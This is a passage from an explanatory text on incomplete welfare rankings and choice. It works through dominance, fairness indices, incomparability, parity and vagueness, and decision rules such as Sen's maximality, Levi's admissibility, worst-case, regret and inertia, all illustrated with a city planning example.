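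The total amounts matter in this example. K and L together contain ten points of health and eight of education, while M and N together contain eight and ten. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that this clash never arises when two people divide a fixed total of each good, but that it can when there are three or more.

### What each way out costs

To compare the possible solutions, we add the doctor, whose life is (9, 7) and who thinks a point of health is worth three points of education. The teacher's life is again (3, 7).

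| Rule | Stallholder and teacher | Doctor and stallholder | Doctor and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance across people | Unranked | Doctor | Doctor |
| Equal weights for everyone | Tie | Doctor | Doctor |
| Dominance only between people with the same values | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |
| Tungodden and Vallentyne's neutrality condition | Tie | Unranked | Unranked |
| Indifference curves that do not cross | Unranked | Doctor | Unranked |
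| Fairness index with an even reference mix | Tie | Doctor | Doctor |

The city could judge every life by the same weights, whatever the person living it thinks. This keeps dominance and can rank everybody, but the city would be telling the stallholder that evening classes would improve her life when she believes the opposite. It could also choose policies that everyone opposes. With equal weights, N gives both people a total of 9, while K gives them 8 and 10, so a planner who dislikes inequality prefers N even though both people prefer K. There is still a serious case for shared weights, because a woman who left school at ten may care little for education precisely because she has had so little of it. Sen's objection to using contentment to measure living standards also applies to values formed in this way. But overruling her would still need a justification, and preserving dominance does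 not provide one.

Dominance causes no contradiction if we apply it only between people who rank all bundles in the same way, but this restricted rule compares almost nobody. If the doctor's values differ even slightly from the stallholder's, it cannot rank a life at (10, 10) above one at (1, 1).

**Neutrality between values.** Tungodden and Vallentyne try to extend this rule without favouring anyone's idea of a good life. Suppose one person values an extra orange as much as two extra apples, and another values an extra apple as much as two extra oranges. Their preferences are mirror images, so neutrality requires that the first person with two apples and one orange be exactly as well off as the second with one apple and two oranges. The stallholder's and the teacher's preferences mirror each other in the same way, so the stallholder at (7, 3) is exactly as well off as the teacher at (3,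 7). If the teacher moved to (4, 8), he would be better off than the stallholder, because (4, 8) dominates (3, 7), the mirror image of her position.

This condition respects everyone's own ranking and never produces a cycle, but it compares people only when their values are identical or mirror images. The doctor's values are neither, and changing the units cannot produce a match because both scales stop at 10. Tungodden and Vallentyne accept that few people may have suitably matching values. They call their theory "extremely weak" and leave it to others to find a way of ranking more people.

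**Curves that do not cross.** One incomplete test can sometimes rank more people. An *indifference curve* connects all the lives that a person considers equally good. Under the test in *Non-parametric well-being comparisons*, the doctor is better off than the stallholder if no life is both at least as good as (9, 7) by the doctor's values and no better than (7, 3) by the stallholder's. No such life exists, because the doctor's curve lies wholly above the stallholder's. The doctor and the teacher are unranked because the doctor would rather have (10, 5) than (9, 7), while the teacher would not give up (3, 7) for (10, 5).

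The test cannot produce a cycle, because if one curve lies above a second and the second lies above a third, the first also lies above the third. It gives no ranking between the apple lover and the orange lover, which seems right. Suppose that each values one favourite fruit at 1,000 of the other. The apple lover's bundle is then worth 1,100 oranges or 1.1 apples to her, while the orange lover's is worth 99 oranges or 99,000 apples to him, so their curves cross. The drawback is that the test needs a lot of information, because the city has to know how people would trade off lives they are not living. The study used an online survey of 2,260 Americans to map such curves for consumption and health.

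Fleurbaey's fairness approach ranks everyone by how much of a reference mix, such as equal amounts of health and education, they would find exactly as good as their actual life. The stallholder at (7, 3) is indifferent between her life and (6.2, 6.2), because each is worth 31 points of education to her. The teacher's answer is also 6.2, and the doctor's is 8.5. This approach respects people's preferences and escapes Arneson's dilemma, because it relies only on how they rank lives for themselves, without imposing common weights or comparing satisfaction.

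In the fruit example, if the reference mix is one apple for each orange, the apple lover's bundle is worth about 1.1 of each fruit and the orange lover's about 98.9 of each. By this measure the orange lover is far better off, although the apple lover has more of both fruits. Dominance now holds only between people whose bundles match the reference mix. Fleurbaey proves that if people may have any ordinary preferences, dominance can apply only within a *thin* set like this one, where one of any two bundles contains at least as much of everything as the other.

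The ranking can depend on the choice of reference, which is a drawback of this approach. If the reference has three points of health for every two of education, the stallholder's life is worth (6.6, 4.4) and the teacher's (8.5, 5.6), so the teacher is better off. If it has two points of health for every three of education, the stallholder is better off. Fleurbaey suggests using an equal share of society's resources as the reference. If one person would prefer an equal share to what he has, and another would not, the first has a reasonable complaint. That is a good reason to choose this reference, but the ranking may then change whenever society's resources do. Tungodden and Vallentyne object that no single reference can be neutral for people whose values have different structures.

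Fleurbaey and Trannoy apply a similar idea to whole distributions. They fix a mix of resources and find the largest stock of it that society could divide without making anyone better off than in the distribution being assessed. The division must be efficient, and no one may get at least as much of everything as someone else and more of something. They rank a distribution higher when this stock is larger. This ranking respects unanimous strict preferences, but some bundle transfers may no longer count as improvements.

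### Is dominance neutral between people?

Suppose the city's AI system has one free place on a health programme and instructions to give it to whoever is worse off. The stallholder is now at (4, 9) and the teacher at (3, 8). The teacher has less of both, so he gets the place under dominance. But the stallholder scores low on the dimension she values most, while the teacher scores high on the one he values most. On the fairness index with an even mix, her life is worth 5 and his 7, so the place should go to her.

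An official who applied the same rule by hand would make the same choice. That choice holds for every set of weights that applies to both people, so the official might well defend it as neutral. Dominance doesn't require choosing among common weights, but it relies on the assumption that common weights are the right way to compare people who disagree. An AI system that presents its comparison as free of value judgements hides that assumption from the people the comparison affects.

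Fleurbaey and Trannoy think dominance remains useful when reliable information about preferences is missing, or when using it would be wrong. Many countries have no market for postgraduate education, for example, so nobody can tell from prices how much people value it. An illegal market in kidneys does reveal how much money poor people would accept for a kidney, but few people would want a welfare assessment to rely on that.

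The size of the gap matters too. Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, discuss a weaker principle, *top-bottom dominance*, which allows comparisons between very well-off people and very badly-off ones. The indifference-curve test suggests how wide the gap needs to be. Suppose the city knows only that no resident values a point of either dimension at more than four points of the other. A life at (9, 7) is then better than one at (2, 1), whatever the two people's values, because their curves can never cross. The same life may not be better than one at (7, 3). A system that has to decide who is worse off could act on the first comparison, but ask the people concerned about their values before acting on the second.

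## Finding out why a pair is unranked

Asking people about their values helps only when the doubt is about their values. Suppose the city has agreed that every dimension should have a weight of at least 0.3. Plans a and d then rank above the other four but remain unranked against each other. The city may be missing a fact about one of the plans, its committee may still be thinking, or the members may disagree. The two plans could also be equally good, or impossible to compare however much anyone learns or thinks about them. The remedy depends on the cause. A survey of bus passengers could supply a missing fact, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement within the committee about how much buses matter.

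Often there is no need to find out why a pair is unranked, because another option is better than both. *Hard Choices* (Jitendranath 2016) gives the example of John, who prefers hot chocolate to both tea and coffee. His choice is easy even if he cannot rank tea against coffee. Similarly, the city does not need to know why b and c are unranked, or why e and f are, because a ranks above all four.

### Causes and checks

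| Cause | What to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | Could any plausible finding rank the pair? | Find out, if the answer is worth the delay |
| Unfinished reflection | Do people's answers still change as they think? | Keep thinking until the deadline |
| Disagreement | Can each person rank the pair alone? | Exchange reasons, then use a fair procedure |
| A tie | Does a slight improvement to one option put it ahead? | Pick either |
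| Incomparability | Does the pair stay unranked after all these checks? | Philosophers disagree |

Checking whether missing facts explain why plans a and d are unranked is partly arithmetic. Plan d would rank above a if d's true mobility score were 9 or more, and below a if that score were 7.25 or less. A trial bus service could therefore show which plan ranks higher if the current score of 8 might be wrong by a whole point, but not if the score is accurate to within half a point.

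A committee can be undecided about a pair even when every member has ranked it. A member who gives health a weight of 0.4 ranks a above d, while another who gives mobility that weight ranks d above a. Each may need to hear the other's reasons, but neither needs more time to think. They may also find that they agree on more than they expected. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, points out that Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could both demand the abolition of slavery, although Smith would probably have wanted a larger role for markets afterwards.

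These causes can occur together, and whether an AI system could tell them apart from people's answers is a further problem.

### Tentative and assertive incompleteness

Sen calls incompleteness *tentative* if more information or thought might remove it. He calls it *assertive* if someone has reasoned as far as possible and concludes that neither option is at least as good as the other.

Sen's example of the assertive kind is Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen argues that Ashraf may finish his reasoning without ranking the two. Ashraf can still judge that losing Nineveh would be better than losing the whole of Syria, so the missing ranking need not come from laziness. He has also answered the question of how the two options compare, because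 he rejects both the claim that saving Nineveh is at least as good as saving the people and the reverse claim.

The distinction does not depend on this example, in which many people would say that a thousand lives obviously matter more. A more serious difficulty is that Ashraf cannot tell when his reasoning is complete. He could believe that no further argument would help and then hear one that does the next day. It therefore makes sense to treat a pair as only tentatively unranked while waiting does little harm.

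However, Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, observe that postponing a choice is useful only if the person expects to be able to rank the options later. Otherwise, having the extra option may even be a burden. They cite the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz has to choose which of her two children will die, and would surely have preferred not to have the choice. For the city, keeping two plans ready for construction costs money, which is wasted if nobody expects to learn anything.

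Even tentative incompleteness does not justify waiting forever. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves because it cannot decide between two haystacks. On Sen's reading, one haystack was probably better and the donkey could not tell which, but either would have been better than starving. Sen says that when a decision is due, advice to collect more information evades the question.

Sen also distinguishes incomparability from the lack of a common unit. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose a banana without measuring both fruits on one scale. Health and mobility have no natural common unit either, yet a ranks above c and d ranks above f. Some of the confusion between the two ideas comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who used "incommensurable" for pairs that most later writers call incomparable.

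### The small-improvement test

A simple test can show that a and d are not tied. Suppose the city adds half a point of health to plan a, giving a+ (8.5, 5, 5). The table shows the scores at the three corners of the admissible range.

| Plan | Health at 0.4 | Education at 0.4 | Mobility at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| a+ | 6.4 | 6.05 | 6.05 |
| d | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

Plan a+ is better than a under every weighting, but d still beats it when mobility has a weight of 0.4. So a+ and d are unranked. As with the cash prize and the life, if a and d were tied, a+ would have to be better than d as well. It is not, so a and d cannot be tied. (The same gap between a+, d and a also allows trades that could leave the city worse off.)

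The test can rule out a tie but not confirm one. Adding a full point to a's health score would rank a above d, but this would not show that the original plans were tied, because the improvement may have been large enough to put a ahead under every weighting in the range. Plan a is unranked against d whenever its health score is between 7.25 and 9. In a complete ranking based on equal weights, only a score of exactly 8 would produce a tie, and any improvement would break it.

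van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, identify exactly what the test assumes. They also show that making an option slightly worse, or changing it without making it better or worse, can serve the same purpose. In each case, we start with two options, neither of which is better than the other.

| Change to one option | Result that rules out a tie | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
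| Improvement | The new version is not better than the other option | Whatever is better than one of two tied options is better than both |
| Worsening | The other option is not better than the new version | Whatever is worse than one of two tied options is worse than both |
| Neutral change | The new version is better or worse than the other option | Whatever ties with one of two tied options ties with both |

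All three assumptions follow from transitivity. A weaker condition, *Suzumura consistency*, says that if each option in a chain is at least as good as the next, the last is not better than the first. With only this condition, the test still proves that some pair among the three options is unranked, but not which pair. For instance, a and d could be tied while a+ and d are unranked.

If we drop this condition too, the test does not prove that anything is unranked. A person could consistently say that a+ is better than a and that d ties with both. This ranking is complete, contains no cycle of better options, and has two optimal options, a+ and d. It is also quite natural for someone who ignores half-point differences between very different plans but notices them between similar ones. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, therefore objects that the test persuades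 only people who already trust transitivity more than completeness. Someone who trusts completeness more could use the same judgements to argue that transitivity fails.

That objection does not affect the city, because a ranking based on a range of weights is always transitive. But the test detects only ties in the city's own ranking. Suppose equal weights are correct, but nobody knows this. Then a and d are tied at 6 points each, and a+ is better than d, but the city would still leave both pairs unranked. To rule out a real tie, the city would have to know that a+ is not better than d. Being unable to say that a+ is better is not enough. Espinoza makes the related objection in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in the word "better".

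### Incomparability and parity

Raz took the results of the test at face value. He considered someone who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist, where neither career is better. He concluded that the two careers are incomparable if a slightly improved version of one is still not better than the other. This account is appealing because it is simple. Raz can accept people's statements that neither career is better and that a small pay rise would not settle the matter, without assuming any hidden facts.

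The main worry is how to choose between unranked options. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, agrees with the many philosophers who think that we can justify choosing between two options only if they are comparable. If so, incomparability would leave us unable to justify some of life's most important choices. Sen replies that a choice needs only to be maximal. The city has good reasons to reject the other four plans, and it may then build either a or d.

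Chang proposes instead that such options are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would conclude that two equally good things are incomparable, and she suggests that people who recognise only three relations may be overlooking one in the same way.

Her main argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other or exactly as creative. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets it out in steps:

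1. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and terrible sculptor, so those two are comparable.
2. A long series of small improvements, each in a single respect, leads from Talentlessi to a sculptor as good as Michelangelo.
3. One such improvement cannot make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart if he was comparable before.
4. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and since none of the usual three relations holds between them, a fourth must.

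Elson replies that this resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. One extra pound never seems to make a poor person rich, but a million of them do. The city's plans show how the third step can fail. Plan a dominates a plan at (5, 5, 5). If that plan's mobility score rises by a tenth of a point at a time until it becomes plan d, plan a still ranks above it when the score is 7.2, but the pair is unranked at 7.3.

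In ordinary judgements the boundary is less precise, which may be why no single step seems to matter. Chang responds that we cannot settle hard comparisons by an arbitrary decision, as we can borderline cases of baldness. Elson points out that this does not successfully defend the third step. Even if Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable, the boundary between sculptors who are comparable with Mozart and those who are not could still be blurred. This seems right and greatly weakens the argument for parity, though it does not show that parity is impossible.

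If a and d are on a par, a reasoned choice between them is still possible, but they are not interchangeable as tied plans would be. Chang's 2002 paper leaves open how to justify choosing between such options. In later work, she argues that people can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a reason to choose it. A city might do this by deciding to become a place where people can get around without a car. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that giving each option a range of values cannot represent parity, so a planner who accepts her view should not treat parity as overlapping scores.

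### Vagueness

The economist and philosopher John Broome argued in 1997 that hard comparisons are cases of vagueness. Just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, there may be no exact weight at which health stops mattering more than mobility. On this view, each admissible weighting is one way of making "better" precise. The claim that a is better than d is true under some weightings and false under others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

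This view uses the same mathematics as the intersection approach, because a plan is definitely better when it is better under every admissible weighting. The two differ on the remaining pairs. Under each weighting, the first plan is better, the second is better, or they tie, so a supporter of this view can accept that one of these three things is true while denying that there is a fact about which.

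Broome's argument against incomparability relies on his *collapsing principle*, which says that if d is not better than a, and it is not definitely false that a is better than d, then a is better than d. In other words, if only one option has any claim to be better, it is better. Suppose that incomparability exists but has a blurred boundary. Near the boundary, it would be unclear whether a was better than some version of d, but clear that this version was not better than a. The principle implies that a is then better, so the boundary cannot be blurred. Since the boundary surely is blurred, Broome concluded that there is no incomparability.

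In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) reject Broome's collapsing principle with an example about a bronze statue. A sculptor is attaching a new crown, and it is not yet clear whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. But the same reasoning implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. So only some of the crown would be part of the statue, which is absurd.

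The case for vagueness does not need this principle, because vagueness also explains why people hesitate over hard comparisons and cannot say where the hesitation begins. If the vagueness account is correct, the city has no hidden answer to discover. It can choose a weighting within the admissible range, much as a law sets an age of adulthood, and should then apply that weighting to similar decisions.

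### More than one permissible ranking

Włodek Rabinowicz, and later Rabinowicz with Alan Hájek, explain value in terms of the preferences people ought to have. One option is better than another if everyone is required to prefer it, and two options are equally good if everyone is required to be indifferent. When more than one attitude is reasonable, none of the usual relations need hold. Everyone must prefer a+ to a, but one resident may prefer d to a+ and another a+ to d without either making a mistake. This explains both the small-improvement test and how thoughtful people can disagree about careers without thinking each other unreasonable.

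Dorr and colleagues object that, on this account, one option can be at least as good as another without being better, even when the other is not at least as good as it. For example, if plan a's health score rose to 9, a would tie with d when mobility has a weight of 0.4 and the other two dimensions have 0.3 each, and it would beat d under every other admissible weighting. If people may use any of these weightings, they must either prefer the improved plan or be indifferent, but they need not prefer it. The improved plan would then be at least as good as d, and d would not be at least as good as the improved plan. That is what "better" normally means, but the account would not count the improved plan as better. The city's rule does, so it avoids the problem.

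On this account, a person who has to choose may follow any permissible preference. When a city has to choose, the question is whose preference should count, so a vote between a and d would be reasonable, but a vote on whether c is better than a would not.

### The case that every pair is comparable

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that there are no unranked pairs, at least in the ordinary sense of "better". If Taylor's paper is not as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. If Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara must be healthier than Sam. Incomparability would make the first inference fail and make the second harder to defend.

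To see why, suppose the line between good plans and the rest falls between a+ and a, so a+ is good and a is not. Plan d is supposed to be unranked against both. But if d is good, it must be better than a, and if it is not good, a+ must be better than d. Either way, d is ranked against one of them. A believer in incomparability could say the line never falls there, but there are also lines for "very good" plans and for "the best" plans. Keeping incomparability clear of all these lines would leave little room for it.

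Many people say of some pairs that neither option is better and that the two are not equally good. Dorr and colleagues think these people mean only that neither is *definitely* better. People also say that a man with thinning hair is not bald but not exactly not bald either, and nobody takes this to show anything new about logic. Unlike Broome, Dorr and colleagues do not rely on the collapsing principle.

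One reply is to define "good" so that the second inference fails. The city could call a plan good if it scores at least 6 under every admissible weighting. Plan a+ is then good and d is not, yet a+ is not better than d, because d scores higher when mobility has a weight of 0.4. Dorr and colleagues would probably answer that this is not what "good" means in English. They accept that people can define technical relations with unranked pairs, and they exempt phrases such as "at least as edifying and entertaining as" from their claim. Dominance is such a relation, so their argument does not undermine it, but it does challenge the inference from "the city's rule does not rank these plans" to "neither plan is better".

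*Consequences of comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2021) concludes that there is almost always exactly one thing we ought to do. This is less demanding than it sounds, since we can say that someone ought to do something but does not have to. Other options may still be permissible, and not knowing which option is best may be a good excuse for choosing another.

These accounts can lead to different choices. Suppose the city can build either a+ or d. If it thinks there are correct weights but does not know them, and considers every weighting in its range equally likely, the expected scores are about 6.17 for a+ and 6 for d, which gives it a reason to build a+. If the two plans are incomparable, the city need not follow that average and can build d without making a mistake.

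## Choosing among the options that remain

Even if the city cannot rank its last few plans, for whatever reason, it still has to build one of them. Suppose its committee has agreed only that every dimension should have a weight of at least 0.2. Plans a, b and d then remain, and more discussion is unlikely to change that before the budget deadline. Critics often object that incomplete orderings leave a planner unable to choose at this point.

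### Sen's answer to the charge of paralysis

Sen's reply is that a maximal plan is enough, so the city can build a, b or d. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he set out how maximal and optimal options are related. For finite sets of options:

1. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal.
2. If the ranking is transitive and at least one option is optimal, the optimal and maximal options are the same.
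3. Every set has a maximal option exactly when the relation "better than" contains no cycles. Transitivity guarantees this but is more than the result needs.
4. The maximal options are the ones that would be optimal if we treated every unranked pair as a tie.

To see why the second result holds, suppose x is optimal and y is maximal. Then x is at least as good as y. Since y is maximal, x is not better than y, so y is also at least as good as x. By transitivity, y is at least as good as every other option.

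The fourth result does not mean that unranked plans are tied. Treating them as ties usually makes the ranking intransitive. For example, a+ (plan a with half a point more health) is better than a, but d would tie with both. Jitendranath (2024) notes in *Optimization and Beyond* that the reverse of this result also fails. If two options cannot be ranked, an optimiser has nothing to choose while a maximiser can choose either, so no rule of picking maximal options can reproduce the optimiser's behaviour.

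Sen argues that Buridan's ass, which cannot rank two haystacks, should eat either one, because both are maximal (no available option is better) and starving is not. In his words, "only an ass will wait for optimization". He objects that people who defend a complete ranking as an aid to decisions are assuming that a choice needs one, which is the point in dispute.

Jitendranath objects that the harm of starving is a reason to rank the haystacks equally. Both would then be optimal, and the story would show nothing about unranked options. This objection does not seem to work, because the harm of starving shows that each haystack is better than no food, but not how the haystacks compare with each other. They could still fail the small-improvement test for a tie, since adding a handful of hay to one might not make it better than the other.

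Bellanca and Biggeri (2013), in *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, describe a version that is harder for Sen. An exhausted donkey reaches a crossroads with oats in one direction and water in the other. It will die of thirst if it eats and of hunger if it drinks. Sen cannot say here that either choice is better than waiting. His argument shows that refusing to choose is a mistake only when refusing is worse than one of the options, as it would be for a city that loses its budget by missing the deadline.

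### Does every choice reveal a hidden score?

If the city builds option a, a sceptic may say that the city must have scored that option highest all along. A theorem that the Polish mathematician Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 seems to support this, because it shows that we can extend any incomplete ordering to a complete one without changing any ranking it already contains.

For a finite set, we can construct the extension one pair at a time. Take an unranked pair, x and y, and put x above y. Transitivity then requires everything at least as good as x to rank above everything that y is at least as good as. Suppose this put some option z above w when w was already at least as good as z. Then y was at least as good as w, w as z, and z as x, so y was already at least as good as x. But x and y were unranked, so this cannot happen. Repeating the step eventually ranks every pair. (For infinite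 sets, the proof relies on the axiom of choice.)

With a minimum weight of 0.2, the city's ordering ranks five pairs among the six plans. Of the 720 ways to list the plans from best to worst, 66 are consistent with all five pairs. Plans a and d each come first in 25 of these lists, and plan b comes first in the other 16. Whichever of these three plans the city builds, the sceptic can find a consistent list that puts it first and attach scores to that list.

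But this doesn't show that the city used any such ranking. Building plan a is consistent with 25 different lists, which disagree about most of the other plans, and also with tossing a coin. Several choices together can rule out a hidden score. Suppose the city picks d when choosing between a+ and d, and separately picks a when choosing between a and d. A score would have to put d at least as high as a+, a+ above a, and a at least as high as d, which is impossible. Each choice is still maximal, but a city that made such choices in sequence might end up worse off.

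### Levi's stricter rule

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought Sen's standard allowed too much. Under Levi's rule, the city may choose a plan only if it comes first under at least one admissible weighting. Levi called this *V-admissibility*, or *E-admissibility* when the disagreement concerns expected utilities. Plans a, b and d pass, since each comes first at one corner of the range.

The two rules give different results for a seventh plan, g (6, 6, 5). Nothing dominates g, because a is worse on education, b is worse on health and mobility, and d is worse on health and education. With a minimum weight of 0.2, g is also unranked against each of the three, so it is maximal and Sen's standard allows it.

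Yet no weighted sum ranks g first. The average of a, b and d is (6, 6, 5⅓), which equals g on health and education and beats it on mobility. If mobility has any weight, the three plans' average score is higher than g's, so at least one of them beats g. If mobility has no weight, their average score equals g's, but the three are not all tied, so at least one still beats g. Szpilrajn's construction can put g first in a complete ranking, but that ranking cannot come from a weighted sum.

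*Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) uses the Iraq War as an example. George wants to stay the course, Tony wants to leave at once, and they have to act together. Each scores his own favourite option 1 and the other's favourite 0. If both give a phased withdrawal 0.4, it scores 0.4 under any weighted average of their views, while one of the other options scores at least 0.5. Levi calls this compromise "second worst" and prohibits it. If both gave it 0.6, it would come first when their views had equal weight, and Levi would allow it. Sen's standard allows the phased withdrawal in both cases, because no other option is better according to both men.

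Whether Levi's rule allows an option can depend heavily on which others are available. It allows the phased withdrawal if the only alternative is staying, or if the only alternative is leaving at once, but not if both are available. Similarly, the city could choose g if any one or two of a, b and d were also available, but not if all three were, even though g is unranked against each of them. Levi accepts this result because he thinks we cannot always judge a choice by comparing options two at a time.

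There is a good argument for excluding g. Suppose the city were willing to draw lots among a, b and d, with an equal chance for each. The expected result would be (6, 6, 5⅓), which dominates g. If the lottery counts as an option, g is no longer maximal, so Sen's standard excludes it too. But residents would get one plan rather than the average of three, with a one-in-three chance that it would be b, whose mobility score is 3. A city that wanted to avoid such a low score could reasonably prefer the certainty of g.

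The case for allowing g is stronger if weighted sums are only an approximation. Suppose one committee member multiplies the scores because she thinks a low score on any dimension undermines the others, and squares education because she cares about it most. Plan g then scores 6 × 6² × 5 = 1,080, against 1,000 for a and d and 960 for b. Levi's rule excludes g only because the city has not considered alternatives to weighted sums.

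### Preparing for the worst

Salo and Hämäläinen's *Preference Programming* reviews methods that give recommendations without exact weights. These methods use dominance to remove options, then apply decision rules to choose among the rest. Two common decision rules are based on how badly each option could turn out.

With the *worst-case* rule, which Danan also uses, the city chooses the plan with the highest minimum score. With the *regret* rule, it calculates how far each plan falls short of the best plan under each weighting, then chooses the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. For both rules, the city again needs to check only the corners of the range.

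| Plan | Shortfall, health at 0.6 | Shortfall, education at 0.6 | Shortfall, mobility at 0.6 | Largest regret | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| b | 1.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| d | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| g | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

Both rules eliminate b and leave a and d tied. Comparing the second-largest regrets or second-lowest scores of a and d does not break the tie, because the two plans have the same three figures in a different order. Plan g does slightly worse than a and d under both rules but much better than b, even though Levi's rule allows b and forbids g.

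Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, show what the worst-case rule adds to an incomplete ordering. They distinguish choices where a person could convince others that she is right from choices where others could not convince her that she is wrong. The first kind gives an incomplete ranking, and the second completes it because she eventually has to decide. Their theorem concerns uncertain probabilities, but the same mathematics applies to weights.

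Under some standard conditions, the completed ranking must follow the worst-case rule if it satisfies two requirements. *Consistency* requires it to keep every ranking on which all the probabilities agree. *Caution* requires it to rank a certain outcome at least as high as an uncertain one, unless the uncertain one does at least as well under every probability. For the city, the equivalent of a certain outcome is a uniform plan, which scores the same on every dimension and so has the same overall score under any weights. A uniform plan that scores 5.7 would rank above plan a, whose worst score is 5.6, even though plan a scores higher under about 84% of the admissible weightings.

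Caution is therefore a strong assumption, and Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that many people find the worst-case rule too extreme. If the city drops Caution but keeps Consistency, it can apply the worst-case rule to a smaller range of weights. If it also requires that mixing two plans with the same third plan never changes their order, it has to choose a single weighting, which brings it back to a welfare score.

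The worst-case rule also depends on where each scale starts. If the city's analysts add one point to every mobility score, the ordering stays the same. But the worst-case score of a and d rises to 5.8 while that of g rises to 6.0, so the rule now picks g. Anyone who uses the rule must be able to say that a 5 for mobility is as good as a 5 for health, whereas the ordering requires no such comparison.

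Regret avoids this problem because it uses only differences between plans, but it can change when the city removes a plan it would not have chosen. Suppose all six plans are available and the city puts no limits on the weights. The largest regret is then 3 for d, 4 for a and 7 for f, so d wins. If f becomes impossible to build, the largest regret for a falls to 3, because a is no longer compared with f on mobility. Plans a and d now tie, although neither plan has changed. The city would need to explain why a plan it would not choose should affect its choice between a and d.

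### Drawing lots and counting votes

Since both rules leave a and d level, the city could toss a coin. A coin toss adds no judgement about which plan is better, and stops officials from using an unranked pair as an excuse to favour their friends. But Bellanca and Biggeri doubt that a coin is always appropriate. They take an example from the philosopher Carla Bagnoli, in which twin sisters are equally talented at music and their mother can afford lessons for only one. The mother thinks tossing a coin would be unjust and senseless, and wants to choose for a reason.

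The mother's discomfort with tossing a coin is understandable, but a coin gives each twin an equal chance. Choosing for a reason she found only because she needed one, such as which girl was born first, seems no fairer to the twin who loses. If one twin wanted the lessons much more, tossing a coin would be wrong, because the mother would already have a good reason to choose that twin.

A lottery also requires the city to decide how likely each plan should be. An equal draw among a, b and d gives each plan a one-in-three chance. The city could instead draw a weighting at random from the admissible range, with all weightings equally likely, and build whichever plan ranks first under it. The chances would then be 43.9% for a, 10.6% for b and 45.5% for d.

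On the same figures, plan d would win an election in which every admissible weighting had one vote. However, a and d tie head to head, and d leads the three-way vote only because b takes more votes from a than from d. Treating all weightings as equally likely is a further assumption, since the committee agreed that each was acceptable but did not agree that they deserved equal support.

Voting by committee members can fail to produce a winner at all. Suppose three members choose weightings from the admissible range.

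| Weights for health, education and mobility | a | b | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.2, 0.55, 0.25 | 5.6 | 6.15 | 5.75 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

Two of the three members prefer a to b, two prefer b to d, and two prefer d to a. Each plan loses to another by two votes to one, so majority voting ranks the three previously unranked plans in a cycle.

Jitendranath argues that choosing any option in such a cycle can be rational, but that choosing among unranked options cannot. Oddly, this means the city would have no justified choice before the vote but could justifiably build any of the three plans after it, even though the vote showed only that every plan loses to another. If picking arbitrarily is acceptable after such a vote, it is hard to see why it was unacceptable before.

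### Staying with the status quo

Another rule is for the city to keep what it has unless it prefers an alternative. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* drops completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty and adds this rule, which he calls *inertia*. He wanted to make precise the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they do not. His theory uses a range of probabilities instead of the admissible weights.

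Under this rule, the city changes plans only when the new plan ranks above the existing one. With a minimum weight of 0.2, a city that already has plan c moves to a, the only plan ranked above c. A city that has f moves to d. The choice therefore depends on the city's existing plan as well as the ordering, so two cities with the same values and options can end up with different plans.

The rule is clearly attractive when change would be hard on people. Residents may have bought homes near the existing clinics, and the city will disrupt their lives only if every admissible weighting supports the move. But people can also complain about staying put. A city that has b would keep it, although a scores higher than b under about 87% of the admissible weightings. A city that has e should leave it, but the rule does not choose among a, b and d, which all rank above e.

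The status quo can also be unclear. If the council approved b last year but has not started building, the status quo could be b or the city as it stands. Officials who understood the rule would have a strong incentive to get their favourite plan approved first, since its opponents would then have to show that another plan was better under every admissible weighting. The review of *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002) reports that Bewley offers three versions of the inertia assumption and regards defending its rationality as a central problem.

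### Is it wrong to pick arbitrarily when the stakes are high?

These rules may seem too casual for decisions about people's lives. Jitendranath illustrates this objection with the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, who must choose between her children. Intuitively, neither option is better, so both are maximal, and on Sen's view she would be justified in picking either. Jitendranath finds this hard to accept, because if any choice is hard in the sense that no option is justified, surely this one is.

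He supports the objection with a proof that three claims cannot all be true:

1. Some choices are hard.
2. Suppose that choosing from a set is not hard, and that choosing between a new option and anything we might pick from the set is not hard either. Then adding the new option does not make the choice hard.
3. A choice is not hard if at least one option is maximal.

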